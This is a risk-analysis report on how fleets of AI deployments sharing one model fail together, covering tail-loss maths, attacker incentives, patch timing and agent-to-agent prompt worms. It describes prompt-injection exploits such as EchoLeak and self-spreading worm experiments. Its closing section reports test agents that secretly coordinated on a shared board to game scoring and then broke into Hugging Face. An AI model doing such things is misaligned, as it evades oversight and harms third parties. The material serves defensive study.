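Security testers usually examine one deployment at a time and report a per-instance estimate, such as a 1% chance of compromise in a year. Scaling this up to an average loss for the whole fleet is simple, and the result is correct even if all the deployments share a model. Estimating the fleet's loss in the worst years, the tail of the distribution, also requires an assumption about how often deployments fail together. The simplest assumption, that they fail independently, can make a fleet that shares a model look far safer than it is.

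The argument has five premises:

1. A test measures the chance that one deployment fails.
2. The fleet's average loss is the same whether or not the failures coincide.
3. The loss in the worst years depends heavily on whether they coincide.
4. Deployments that share a model are more likely to fail together.
5. Attackers reuse an exploit that works, so a shared weakness leads to many actual compromises.

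The statements about averages and worst years are mathematically true wherever losses add up across deployments, but those about shared models and attackers need evidence.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. These failures could be independent, or they could come only from a common shock, an event that raises the failure probability of many deployments at once. In the second case, there is a 2% chance each year that an exploit compromises half the fleet, and otherwise no deployment is compromised.

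| Deployments compromised per year | Independent failures | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all years | 10 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 5% of years | 17 | 200 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | 19 | 500 |

A tester who examined one deployment from either fleet would report the same 1% risk, since a 2% chance of a common shock times a 50% chance of compromise is 1%. The two fleets also have the same average number of compromises, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are independent. But in the fleet exposed to the common shock, the worst five years in every hundred average 200 compromises, because two of those years have 500 each and the other three have none.

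Risk analysts call this average over the worst X% of outcomes the expected shortfall. Value at risk, a more familiar measure, is the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability. At the 5% level, value at risk is 15 deployments for the independent fleet. It is zero for the other fleet because the shock occurs in only 2% of years, so that fleet would look safer by this measure alone, even though it can lose half its deployments at once.

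The common-shock fleet has the highest expected shortfall at the 5% level that a fleet with this average can have. If the worst 5% of years averaged more than 200 compromises, those years alone would push the yearly average above 10. An analyst who knows only the 1% figure can therefore put the expected shortfall between about 17, if failures are independent, and 200. Testing single deployments more thoroughly won't narrow that range.

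Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent had the same limitation. They set limits on the harm from a single session and then changed the attacker's behaviour. Doubling the chance of an attack breached the limit on financial loss, but raising the correlation between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80 breached no limits. Correlation affects how many sessions go wrong together, which per-session limits don't measure.

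The analysis above applies to damage that adds up across deployments. When an attack needs only one success, dependence between deployments lowers the risk. The chance that at least one deployment is compromised in a year is almost 100% in the independent fleet and 2% in the common-shock fleet.

### The part of the loss that a large fleet doesn't average out

Nagaraj and Lee, whose formula for a single agent's expected harm appeared earlier, prove a general version of this result. They split each deployment's loss into a shared part and an individual part:

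Loss of deployment k = aₖ × M × B + ξₖ

- B is 1 if the common shock occurs during the period and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that it occurs is p.
- M is the average loss per deployment when the shock occurs.
- aₖ is deployment k's exposure to the shock, scaled so that the fleet's average exposure is 1.
- ξₖ is deployment k's ordinary loss from causes of its own. Ordinary losses have the mean μ and are independent of each other and of the shock.
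- τ sets the tail. With τ at 95%, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

In a large fleet, good and bad luck in the ordinary losses cancel out. The average loss per deployment then approaches μ in a period without a shock and M + μ in a period with one. Suppose that p ≤ 1 − τ, so that all the shock periods fit within the worst share of outcomes. Shock periods take up p of that share and ordinary periods fill the remaining 1 − τ − p. The average over the whole share is:

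Expected shortfall per deployment → [p(M + μ) + (1 − τ − p)μ] / (1 − τ) = M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

The expected loss per deployment is M × p + μ, where M × p comes from the shock and μ from ordinary losses. The expected shortfall, which averages only the worst 1 − τ share of outcomes, keeps μ the same but multiplies the shock's contribution by 1 / (1 − τ), or 20 for the worst 5%. If p is larger than 1 − τ, the worst share consists entirely of shock periods and the expected shortfall is M + μ. The expected shortfall per deployment doesn't depend on the number of deployments, so adding more can't reduce it.

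In the fleet of 1,000, the shock compromises half the deployments on average, so M is 0.5. With p at 2%, τ at 95% and no ordinary losses, the formula gives an expected shortfall of 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.2 per deployment, or 200 for the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the theorem with M at 1, p at 3% and ordinary losses μ at 0.15. The expected loss is then 0.18 and the expected shortfall is 0.75. In their simulation of up to 2,048 agents, the shortfall settled at 0.752.

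M is the loss given the exploit, Σ (r × t × g × s), divided by the number of deployments. The loss formula doesn't include p, the probability that somebody finds and uses such an exploit in the period, so p has to be estimated separately.

Nagaraj and Lee trace the theorem to a credit model by Vasicek, which Gordy developed further in the early 2000s. In that model, a borrower defaults when a hidden score crosses a threshold, and the score depends partly on the state of the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. Across a bank's many small loans, individual luck largely averages out, but a recession doesn't, because it hits all the borrowers at once. For deployments of one AI model, an exploit takes the place of the recession.

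In most fleets an exploit can't reach every deployment, and Nagaraj and Lee have a second formula for irreversible harm in a partly exposed fleet. (They write the exposed share as g, which here already stands for the guard pass rate, so it becomes e.)

Expected shortfall per deployment → θφ₀ + θ × e × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − c) × p / (1 − τ)

- θ is the loss when the irreversible harm happens.
- φ₀ is the probability of that harm in normal conditions, and φ is the probability for an exposed deployment during the shock.
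- e is the share of the fleet exposed to the shock.
- c is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 if the owners have removed the permission that the harm requires.

The same condition, p ≤ 1 − τ, applies. Suppose the harm costs $10,000 and has a 0.1% chance in normal conditions and a 40% chance under the shock, which occurs in 2% of years. With the whole fleet exposed and no prevention, the worst 5% of years cost an average of about $1,600 per deployment. If only a quarter of the fleet is exposed, the figure falls to about $410. Cutting the harmful permission by three quarters across the whole fleet would have the same effect, because e and 1 − c enter the formula only as a product. Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because of the earlier assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action.

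They also simulated 256 agents and calculated how much capital per agent would cover losses at the 99% level.

| Agents | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 |

Sharing a model raises the whole fleet's requirement from about $39,000 to about $200,000. Pooling still removes roughly two thirds of the requirement, since the $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs, although Nagaraj and Lee write that agents on one model earn essentially no benefit from diversification. The calculation covers only losses that the owner could in principle recover, so it omits the irreversible transfers that dominate the average loss elsewhere in their simulation.

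The paper is preliminary, and Nagaraj and Lee describe its parameters as illustrative. They chose the correlation that produces the fivefold gap, and nobody has measured that correlation for real agents. The theorem is more robust because it doesn't depend on particular values, but it assumes a common shock and doesn't show that sharing a model creates one.

### How a shared model creates a common shock

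The transfer tests described earlier give this step mixed support. Many jailbreaks carried over between models with the same base, but changing the system prompt alone could sharply reduce an attack's success rate.

Shared models can also cause correlated errors in automated decisions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with a formal account of this problem in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker and still make everyone worse off once they all use it, because they make the same mistakes. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often systems built on shared components reject the same people. Nobody is trying to cause these errors, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, so correlation under attack could well be higher.

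*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that switching vendors doesn't help if both run the same model. It proposes measuring this dependence by comparing how closely firms' errors coincide when they share a model and when they don't, then repeating the comparison after each firm has fine-tuned the model on its own data. The same method would work for exploits.

The same paper notes that when the provider fixes a defect in a shared model, every firm using the model benefits. A fix can shorten a shock, but it doesn't help deployments that are already compromised.

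### Wrong-way risk

The average can also be wrong if an analyst multiplies separate averages of the factors. The first section showed this for deployments that differ in severity, and the same error occurs when an attack worsens several factors at once.

Bankers speak of wrong-way risk when the amount a trading partner owes tends to rise just as that partner becomes less able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee apply the term to agents, because one successful attack can raise the probability of harm, the severity and the agent's reach together. In their simulation, 3% of sessions come under attack, and an attack changes three settings at once:

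| Setting | Normal session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a financially harmful action per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of the loss the owner can't recover | 15% | 75% |
| Reach, relative to normal | 1 | 2.5 |

In a 12-step session, an attack raises the chance of at least one harmful action from about 5% to 91%. Multiplying the three changes together makes the expected recoverable loss in an attacked session about 240 times that of a normal one.

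Nagaraj and Lee then compared two ways of calculating the average loss over all sessions, this time including irreversible transfers. Multiplying the separate averages gave $838 per session, but the true average was 2.1 times as much, $1,775. The error was concentrated in the worst outcomes, and attacks accounted for 98% of the most costly 1% of sessions.

The factors in the loss formula can also rise together from one exploit to another. Suppose nine exploits in ten are weak. They work on 20% of the deployments they reach, get past guards 10% of the time and take $1,000 from each victim. The tenth is strong, with a transfer rate of 60%, a guard pass rate of 50% and a severity of $5,000. The average transfer rate is 24%, the average guard pass rate is 14% and the average severity is $1,400. Multiplying these averages gives $47 per reached deployment, but the correct average is $168, because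 the strong exploit costs $1,500 per reached deployment and the weak ones only $20.

To avoid this error, testers can record t, g and s for each exploit, multiply them, and then average the products across exploits. The strong exploit also needs its own scenario, because in a year when somebody uses it, M depends on its $1,500 rather than the average of $168.

### Why attackers may prefer widely shared models

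A weakness that a thousand deployments share does little damage unless attackers use it repeatedly, and records of conventional attacks suggest that they do. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reviews several studies which found that attackers rely on very few of the flaws available to them. One study found fewer than twenty exploits worldwide that attackers had used before the vendor knew of the flaw, and two of these accounted for two million attacks. Exploit kits, which criminals trade as ready-made packages, carried only three or four exploits each in the years before the review. Attackers kept using the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale.

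There is some evidence of the same habit with prompt injection. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack one another with injected text. Among players who went on to attack somebody, those who had received a successful attack were 31 percentage points more likely to reuse its text than those who had received a failed one. Reuse often followed within hours. But in 61% of cases the recipient attacked nobody in the following week, and a successful attack made recipients no more likely to start attacking. Players risk no prison sentence and earn no ransom, so these rates may not apply to crime.

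Popularity can also attract attackers. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) compared the hundreds of millions of identical software copies on the internet to intensive farming and called them a particularly attractive target. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), the incentive to attack a system grows with how widely people use it and how critical it is, although attackers still choose the easiest targets first.

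Nagaraj and Lee turn this trade-off into a threshold. An attacker can go after the shared model, which is expensive and may bring severe punishment, or rob a single victim. If his gain equals the loss he causes, the shared model is the better target once the fleet is larger than:

(cost of attacking the model + expected punishment − cost of attacking one victim + gain from one victim) / gain per deployment

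Suppose an exploit for the shared model costs $300,000 to develop, carries an expected punishment equivalent to a $200,000 loss, and earns $500 per deployment. Robbing one wealthy victim instead costs $10,000 and earns $50,000, a profit of $40,000. The exploit must earn $540,000 to match that profit, so the threshold is 1,080 deployments. For a state-backed saboteur who fears no punishment, the threshold falls to 680.

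Above the threshold, attackers gain more from compromising a larger fleet, so p may rise as the fleet grows. If doubling the fleet also doubled p from 1% to 2%, the shock's contribution to expected shortfall would double per deployment and quadruple in total. A risk estimate that treats p as fixed would miss this.

This economic model assumes that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the fleet while the cost of the attack stays the same. But the provider of a popular AI model can afford better defences, and the evidence on guards showed that the cost of breaking them varies widely between developers. A model with many users and weak safeguards is the most attractive target. For a popular, well-defended model, the threshold could be larger than any existing fleet.

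Nagaraj and Lee also use the attacker's choice of target to explain why past incidents may be a poor guide to the tail. Most attackers want money and pick easy targets, so most recorded incidents are theirs. A rare saboteur who attacks the shared model may cause a larger loss than any of them. If the yearly probability of his attack is at least the share of years counted as the tail (5% for the worst 5% of years, for example), the expected shortfall equals the loss he causes, whatever the other attackers do. This follows almost directly from assuming that he exists and causes the largest loss. The argument is a reason to include such a scenario in an estimate, but it doesn't provide a way to find the scenario's probability.

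### From a small test to a large volume of queries

Tests of a single deployment also tend to miss rare failures because they are short. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching it. A fleet of 1,000 deployments that each handle 1,000 queries a day has a 63% chance of producing at least one such answer on any given day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate these rare failures from a small test. Most tests record only whether each query produced a bad answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a query will produce one, which they call its elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

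The highest elicitation probability in a batch tends to rise with the size of the batch, as more queries mean more chances to include an unusually effective one. The method assumes that this rise follows a regular pattern. Writing Q for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the quantity −log(−log Q) increases along a straight line as log n increases. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger volumes. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in volume multiplies −log Q by two thirds:

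| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability of the best query, Q |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |

Among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to work about one time in eight, but a developer who tested only 1,000 might conclude that no query works more than 1% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for predicting the most effective query, 72% were. They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the bad output:

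1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. With a test of 1,000 queries, the forecasts of this aggregate risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That error is large, but a test that finds no failures gives no estimate.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles a fleet of deployments. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among tens of thousands. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where no tested prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. However, nobody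 was attacking the model, and its multiple-choice answers may differ from its behaviour in a real product.

The method can help estimate how soon somebody will come across an input that works, but not how many deployments that input would compromise, so it contributes to p and not to M. It also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who finds the query that works one time in eight will stop sending the others and send that one everywhere. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers could break the assumption, and they checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in query volume.

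### How far varied configurations weaken the dependence

It is unrealistic to assume that an exploit will compromise either every deployment or none, because owners write different system prompts, connect different tools and add different guards, any of which can stop it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a provider usually offers several model families with different failure modes, so even one provider's customers don't all share the same weaknesses.

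In the formula, variety lowers M. Here are four fleets of 1,000 deployments, all with an average of 10 compromises a year:

| How the failures arise | Average over the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 17 |
| A 2% shock compromises a tenth of the fleet, and the rest of the risk is independent | 52 |
| Ten separate model families each have their own 2% shock, which compromises half the family | 67 |
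| A 2% shock compromises half the fleet | 200 |

Splitting the fleet into ten families cuts the expected shortfall by two thirds, but the shortfall is still four times what it would be if deployments were compromised independently. Even a shock that compromises one deployment in ten and accounts for only a fifth of the average loss triples losses in the worst years.

Research on conventional software supports this middle position. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) modelled attacks on networks that run different versions of the same programs, and found that more diversity can improve security as long as there are some flaws the attacker can't exploit. But when the researchers assumed that the versions had independent flaws, they overestimated how much diversity adds to the attacker's effort. Different system prompts provide even less diversity than separately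 written programs, because the underlying model is the same.

The objection is right that 200 is an upper bound and that many fleets will be well below it. But to justify using 17, an analyst would have to show that working exploits almost never transfer between deployments, and many did in the transfer tests.

### Limits on how many victims an attacker can exploit

An attacker who compromises 500 deployments may have time to rob only some of them, because reading stolen mail, finding what is valuable and moving money without getting caught all take work. If he can profit from only 100 of the 500, the expected shortfall in the example falls from 200 harmed deployments to 40, and the yearly average falls from 10 to 2. Harm in the worst years is still 20 times the average, compared with less than three times in an independent fleet with the same average.

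The nearest data on attackers' capacity come from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots* (2023) found that most attackers were casual, worked on a small scale and tended to stay within particular regions. Only 8.3% attacked several honeypots and several services on them. This suggests that most attackers would not exploit a whole fleet, but the tail depends on the few who would. The study also covers conventional intrusions rather than attacks on AI agents.

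Capping the estimate at what one attacker can do may also leave out damage by others who get the exploit later. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how this usually happens with websites. The hacker who discovers an exploit keeps it private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites, then sells it or publishes it to gain a reputation. Less skilled attackers then add it to their tools and cause a second wave of break-ins.

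Prompt injection could loosen the limit further, because the victim's own agent carries out much of the attack. An injected instruction could make each mail assistant search for passwords and send them out, with no attention from the attacker until the results arrive. The attacker still has to use the passwords, though other software can automate part of that. A capacity limit is more plausible for elaborate fraud than for data theft or sabotage, so it makes sense to apply it by type of harm instead of to the whole fleet.

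### Tests that overstate the per-instance rate

The last objection is that the 1% may be too high, in which case a per-instance estimate could overstate the damage. Testers search for attacks that work, and Jones and colleagues warn that this kind of optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Competition results have a similar bias, because the best of thousands of attacks owes part of its score to luck.

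Jones and colleagues add that optimisation can also miss failures, for instance if testers search in the wrong place or stop too early, so the bias can go either way and will sometimes make the estimate too high. Suppose the test puts the risk at 1% per deployment, but the true risk is 0.1% because the shock that compromises half the fleet has a yearly probability of only 0.2%. An analyst who trusts the test and assumes independence expects 10 compromises a year, when the true average is 1.

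Overstating the rate of compromise raises the tail estimate, while ignoring the dependence between deployments lowers it. The analyst estimates an average of 17 over the worst 5% of years, close to the true figure of 20, because the two errors nearly cancel. Over the worst 1% of years they don't, and the analyst estimates 19 when the true figure is 100. An analyst who suspects that a test exaggerates the risk can lower the rate, but still has to model the dependence separately.

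## How long the exploit stays usable and whether it spreads

The loss formula uses a fixed value for the reached fraction r, but in a real attack r grows over time. An attacker may need weeks to send the malicious input to thousands of deployments, and an effective fix stops them from compromising more. The damage can also grow without further work by the attacker if compromised agents pass the exploit to others.

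### The exposure window

Five events determine how long an exploit can do damage:

- Discovery: somebody finds the exploit.
- First use: an attacker uses it against a real deployment.
- Detection: the provider or an owner learns of it.
- Fix: somebody develops a change that stops it.
- Adoption: the change takes effect in a particular deployment.

A deployment's exposure window runs from an attacker's first use of the exploit until the deployment adopts the fix. If a researcher finds the exploit first and reports it privately, the provider may fix it before any attacker uses it, in which case there is no exposure window.

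Suppose an attacker tries 20 new deployments a day, picked at random from a fleet of 10,000. The provider notices after ten days and has a fix five days later. By then the attacker has reached 300 deployments, or 3% of the fleet. Whether the number stops there depends on how quickly the fix takes effect everywhere.

Conventional software gives an idea of how slowly fixes can be adopted. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked how long fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took to reach the monthly versions that Android uses. The median was 21.5 days, but 39% of cases were still unpatched after 30 days and 8.5% after 90 days. For eight cases on Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days. Attackers can still use known flaws in the meantime. Of the 17 working exploits the researchers verified, 12 succeeded in at least nine trials out of ten.

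If owners in the example adopted the fix at the pace of the monthly Android kernels, the average delay would be about 39 days. This is how many vulnerable deployments the attacker would reach if he carried on at the same rate:

| How the fix reaches the fleet | Vulnerable deployments attacked |
|---|---|
| The provider updates everything at once | 300 |
| Owners update at the pace of the Android kernels | About 1,100 |
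| Nobody updates for a year after the fix | 7,600 |

These numbers still have to be multiplied by the transfer rate and the guard pass rate to give the number of compromised deployments.

The rate of attack can rise as an exploit spreads, so assuming a constant rate is a simplification. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for jailbreak detectors, describes a pattern in which a few users discover a jailbreak and share it, and many others then adopt it. If attacks double every week, about half of them happen in the last week before the fix, so fixing the fault a week sooner would roughly halve the damage.

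If an attack is fast, it may not matter how long the exploit stays usable. An attacker who emails all 10,000 deployments within an hour will have finished before anyone notices, and a fix on day 15 will only prevent a second attempt.

### Central fixes and local updates

A provider can protect every deployment it hosts at once, which is the main reason to worry less about shared models. It can add a filter, retrain the model or remove a feature that lets data out, and customers such as dentists and estate agents are protected without doing anything. If each firm ran its own model, each would have to find and fix the problem itself, and many would never hear of it.

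When software depends on many separate maintainers, repairs can take months. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) examined libraries from Apache, a large family of open-source projects, and found a median of 117 days between the disclosure of a flaw and the first release without it. The longest delay was 4,339 days, almost 12 years, which the study attributes to poor maintenance or abandoned libraries. Firms that use a library then need more time to install the new release.

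No provider can update weights that somebody has downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the owners of the exposed Ollama servers counted earlier would each have to install it, and some may have forgotten that their server exists.

Retraining a newer version of the model does not fix deployments pinned to an older one. If the provider hosts the pinned version, the provider can still put a filter in front of it or retire it, though retiring it may break the deployment owner's product. An analyst can divide the deployments into hosted current versions, hosted pinned versions and self-hosted copies, and estimate a separate exposure window for each group.

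A quick central fix also limits how long a jailbreak stays usable, though one success may be enough to cause the full harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks. Someone who needs help with a long project might get answers to only a few questions before the jailbreak stops working and they have to find another. The paper has no data on whether a real developer could keep up that pace.

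### EchoLeak

The best-documented central fix for an AI exploit is the one for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its users' emails and company files. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could have stolen data by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. The exploit got past several defences in sequence, including Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections.

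The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that a complete solution took five months and that disclosure waited until then. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and, as SecurityWeek reported, told customers they didn't need to do anything.

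Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and said that no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no known exploitation in its 14 June assessment, which appears in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). CISA judged that attackers could automate exploitation of the flaw and could gain total control of the affected component.

Every customer got the fix as soon as Microsoft changed its servers, so adoption took no time. But the fix itself took four to five months, longer than the median for the Apache libraries. Customers avoided harm because a researcher found the flaw and kept it private. If a criminal had found it in January and Microsoft had needed just as long, every customer would have been exposed for months to an attack that only requires sending an email. The case supports assuming no adoption delay for hosted products, but not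 a short time between detection and fix.

### How often variants come back

A fix may stop the reported exploit but not a slightly different one. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The vendors' earlier fixes each protected only one product, so Copilot was still vulnerable.

Some exploits also keep working on new model versions, as the reruns of competition attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor showed. An attacker with a collection of old exploits could therefore expect some to still work after an upgrade without changes.

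Users invent new jailbreaks as providers improve their models' training, so *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes continually retraining detectors on data they have labelled themselves. This could speed up detection because retraining wouldn't have to wait for people to label new attacks, but a detector that labels its own training data may also learn to repeat its mistakes.

Public evidence on AI fixes consists mostly of single cases like EchoLeak, so the literature doesn't yet give a typical repair time or show how often exploits reappear after a fix. The safety case suggests a way to measure the reappearance rate. Whenever testers find a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions and gives each to a different tester. The developer could then estimate how much protection the fix adds from the share of versions that still work after it and the time testers need to find another that works.

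Until such data exist, it makes sense to count variants as extensions of the same exposure window. If each fix holds for ten days before a new variant appears, and the provider takes five days to stop each variant, the fleet is exposed a third of the time while the attacker persists.

### Spread between agents

One agent can infect another by writing something the other will read, such as an email, a shared document or a message in a group chat. If the text contains both the exploit and an instruction to pass it on, each compromised agent can compromise more agents.

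The size of the outbreak depends mainly on b, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent infects while nearly all the others are still uninfected. Nagaraj and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists behind the earlier common-shock result, calculate b by multiplying an agent's average number of contacts by the chance that the exploit works on each one. In their model, contacts are random and each compromised agent gets one chance to infect each of its contacts.

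When b is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. With b at 0.8, one compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average, they infect 0.64 more, and the total comes to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, however large the fleet is.

When b is above 1, an outbreak may still die out early by luck. If it doesn't, it grows until the compromised agents have few uninfected contacts left. It then reaches a share S of the fleet, which solves:

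S = 1 − exp(−bS)

The equation follows from the chance that an agent escapes infection. If a share S of the fleet is compromised, each agent receives on average b × S infection attempts that would succeed. With random contacts, the chance of receiving none is exp(−bS), which must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S.

The chance that a single starting agent sets off a large outbreak is also S, so the average outbreak is much smaller than a large one:

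| b | Share reached by a large outbreak (S) | Average share per starting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |

Near the threshold, a small error in b can greatly change the estimated size of an outbreak. In a fleet of 10,000, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 10 agents on average when b is 0.9, but a large outbreak reaches about 3,100 when b is 1.2. Few of the transfer tests described earlier are precise enough to distinguish these values.

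An attacker who exploits a shared model will usually attack many deployments directly. If these attacks compromise a share f of the fleet, equal to r × t × g, the final compromised share S, including spread, solves S = 1 − (1 − f) × exp(−bS). With f at 1%, S is about 4.5% when b is 0.8 and about 59% when b is 1.5. Even when b is below the threshold of 1, spread can therefore raise the total to several times the direct damage.

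Fixes lower b because they leave fewer agents to infect. If b is 1.5, protecting a randomly chosen third of the agents lowers b to 1, so a fix can prevent a large outbreak well before every owner has adopted it. The fix has to arrive early, though, because it does nothing for agents already compromised.

These formulas apply only to the part of the fleet whose agents read one another's output. A closed chatbot doesn't read other agents' output, and the dentists' assistants may never exchange messages with the estate agents' assistants. Contacts between real agents are also uneven, because a few agents write to thousands of others and most write to very few.

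### Separating the fleet into segments

Owners can limit an outbreak by dividing agents into segments that can't communicate with each other. An outbreak that starts from one agent stays within that agent's segment, so with m equal segments it reaches at most S/m of the fleet. With b = 1.5 and ten segments, the cap is 5.8% instead of 58%.

The formula assumes that agents have as many contacts as before, all within their own segment. If the owners cut the links between segments without replacing them, b also falls, and the outbreak may never become large.

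The cap fails when the attacker starts in several segments. Starting large outbreaks in four of the ten would compromise about 23% of the fleet, and starting them in all ten would compromise the full 58%. A single starting agent has only a 58% chance of setting off a large outbreak in its segment, but five starting agents raise that to almost 99%. If the exploit travels by email, the extra attempts take almost no effort. Nagaraj and Lee accept this weakness and say that their cap applies to accidental failures that begin at a single point. Segmentation limits the damage from each entry point, so its value against an attacker depends on how many entry points the attacker can use.

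Agents may also be connected in ways their owners haven't blocked. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared credentials, from persuasion, in which a compromised agent sends another a request that looks authorised. If each compromised agent infects, on average, 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, b is 1.2 and a large outbreak is possible, although neither route could sustain one alone.

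This addition assumes that a persuaded agent can infect others by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasion, at least one route has to exceed 1 by itself to cross the threshold, and neither does in the example. If persuasion alone exceeds 1, dividing up the technical network no longer caps the outbreak. Owners would also have to restrict which agents can send text to which others, or stop agents from acting on another agent's request as if it came from their user.

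### Laboratory work on self-spreading prompts

The idea of a self-copying prompt is older than most of today's agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two projects from 2024. Morris II showed that such prompts could spread between AI applications, and Prompt Infection showed that malicious instructions could pass directly from one model to another. Both projects tested much simpler systems than those now in use.

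*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the agent that runs on its owner's device, in an isolated network. The tests combined five models, three ways of delivering the attack and three malicious tasks. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The success rate was highest, at 82%, when the attack arrived through an add-on from a community marketplace.

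To get b, the 63% success rate has to be multiplied by the number of contacts per compromised agent. Two contacts would give 1.26, which is above the threshold, while one would give 0.63, which is below it. The laboratory setup fixed who talked to whom, so it can't be used to estimate how many contacts a real agent has.

In separate tests, the infection passed through up to five agents in a row. It weakened mainly because each model reworded the text before passing it on. An estimate that applies the first step's success rate to every later step would therefore be too high for attacks that travel as text.

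Running the agents' tools in OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found none with the controls that could break the cycle turned on. An adapted version of the attack infected agents built on another framework, Hermes Agent, at similar rates, so the weakness isn't confined to OpenClaw's code.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how many other agents each infected agent went on to infect. That number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, and the total number of infected agents grew at a roughly steady pace instead of exponentially. An infected agent's position in the network affected how far its influence travelled. In one run, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single starting agent. If real outbreaks are this uneven, an average b will hide most of the risk, because much depends on whether the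 exploit reaches a widely read agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report appeared in August.

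OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

The agents set up the message board themselves, with no outside attacker planting an instruction or choosing a target. They often did so because their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that protect its commercial products. The incident therefore gives no value for t or g, but it shows how behaviour spread among agents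 that mostly ran on one model.

The 700 agents that took part were at most a few per cent of those launched, even though about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model. Different tasks and different limits on working time were enough to keep most agents away from the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to reach it.

Among the agents that used the board, participation in the attack depended more on contact than on refusal. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Most of the other board users seem to have been inactive at the time. Overall, 700 of the 1,200 board users took part. This share matches the 58% that the threshold model gives for b = 1.5 only by coincidence, since the model's percentage refers to a whole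 fleet and the 1,200 were only the agents that had found the board.

The 90% isn't a transfer rate either, because many agents had come to the board already looking for a way to cheat. A random agent might have been much less willing. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could cut the tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold.

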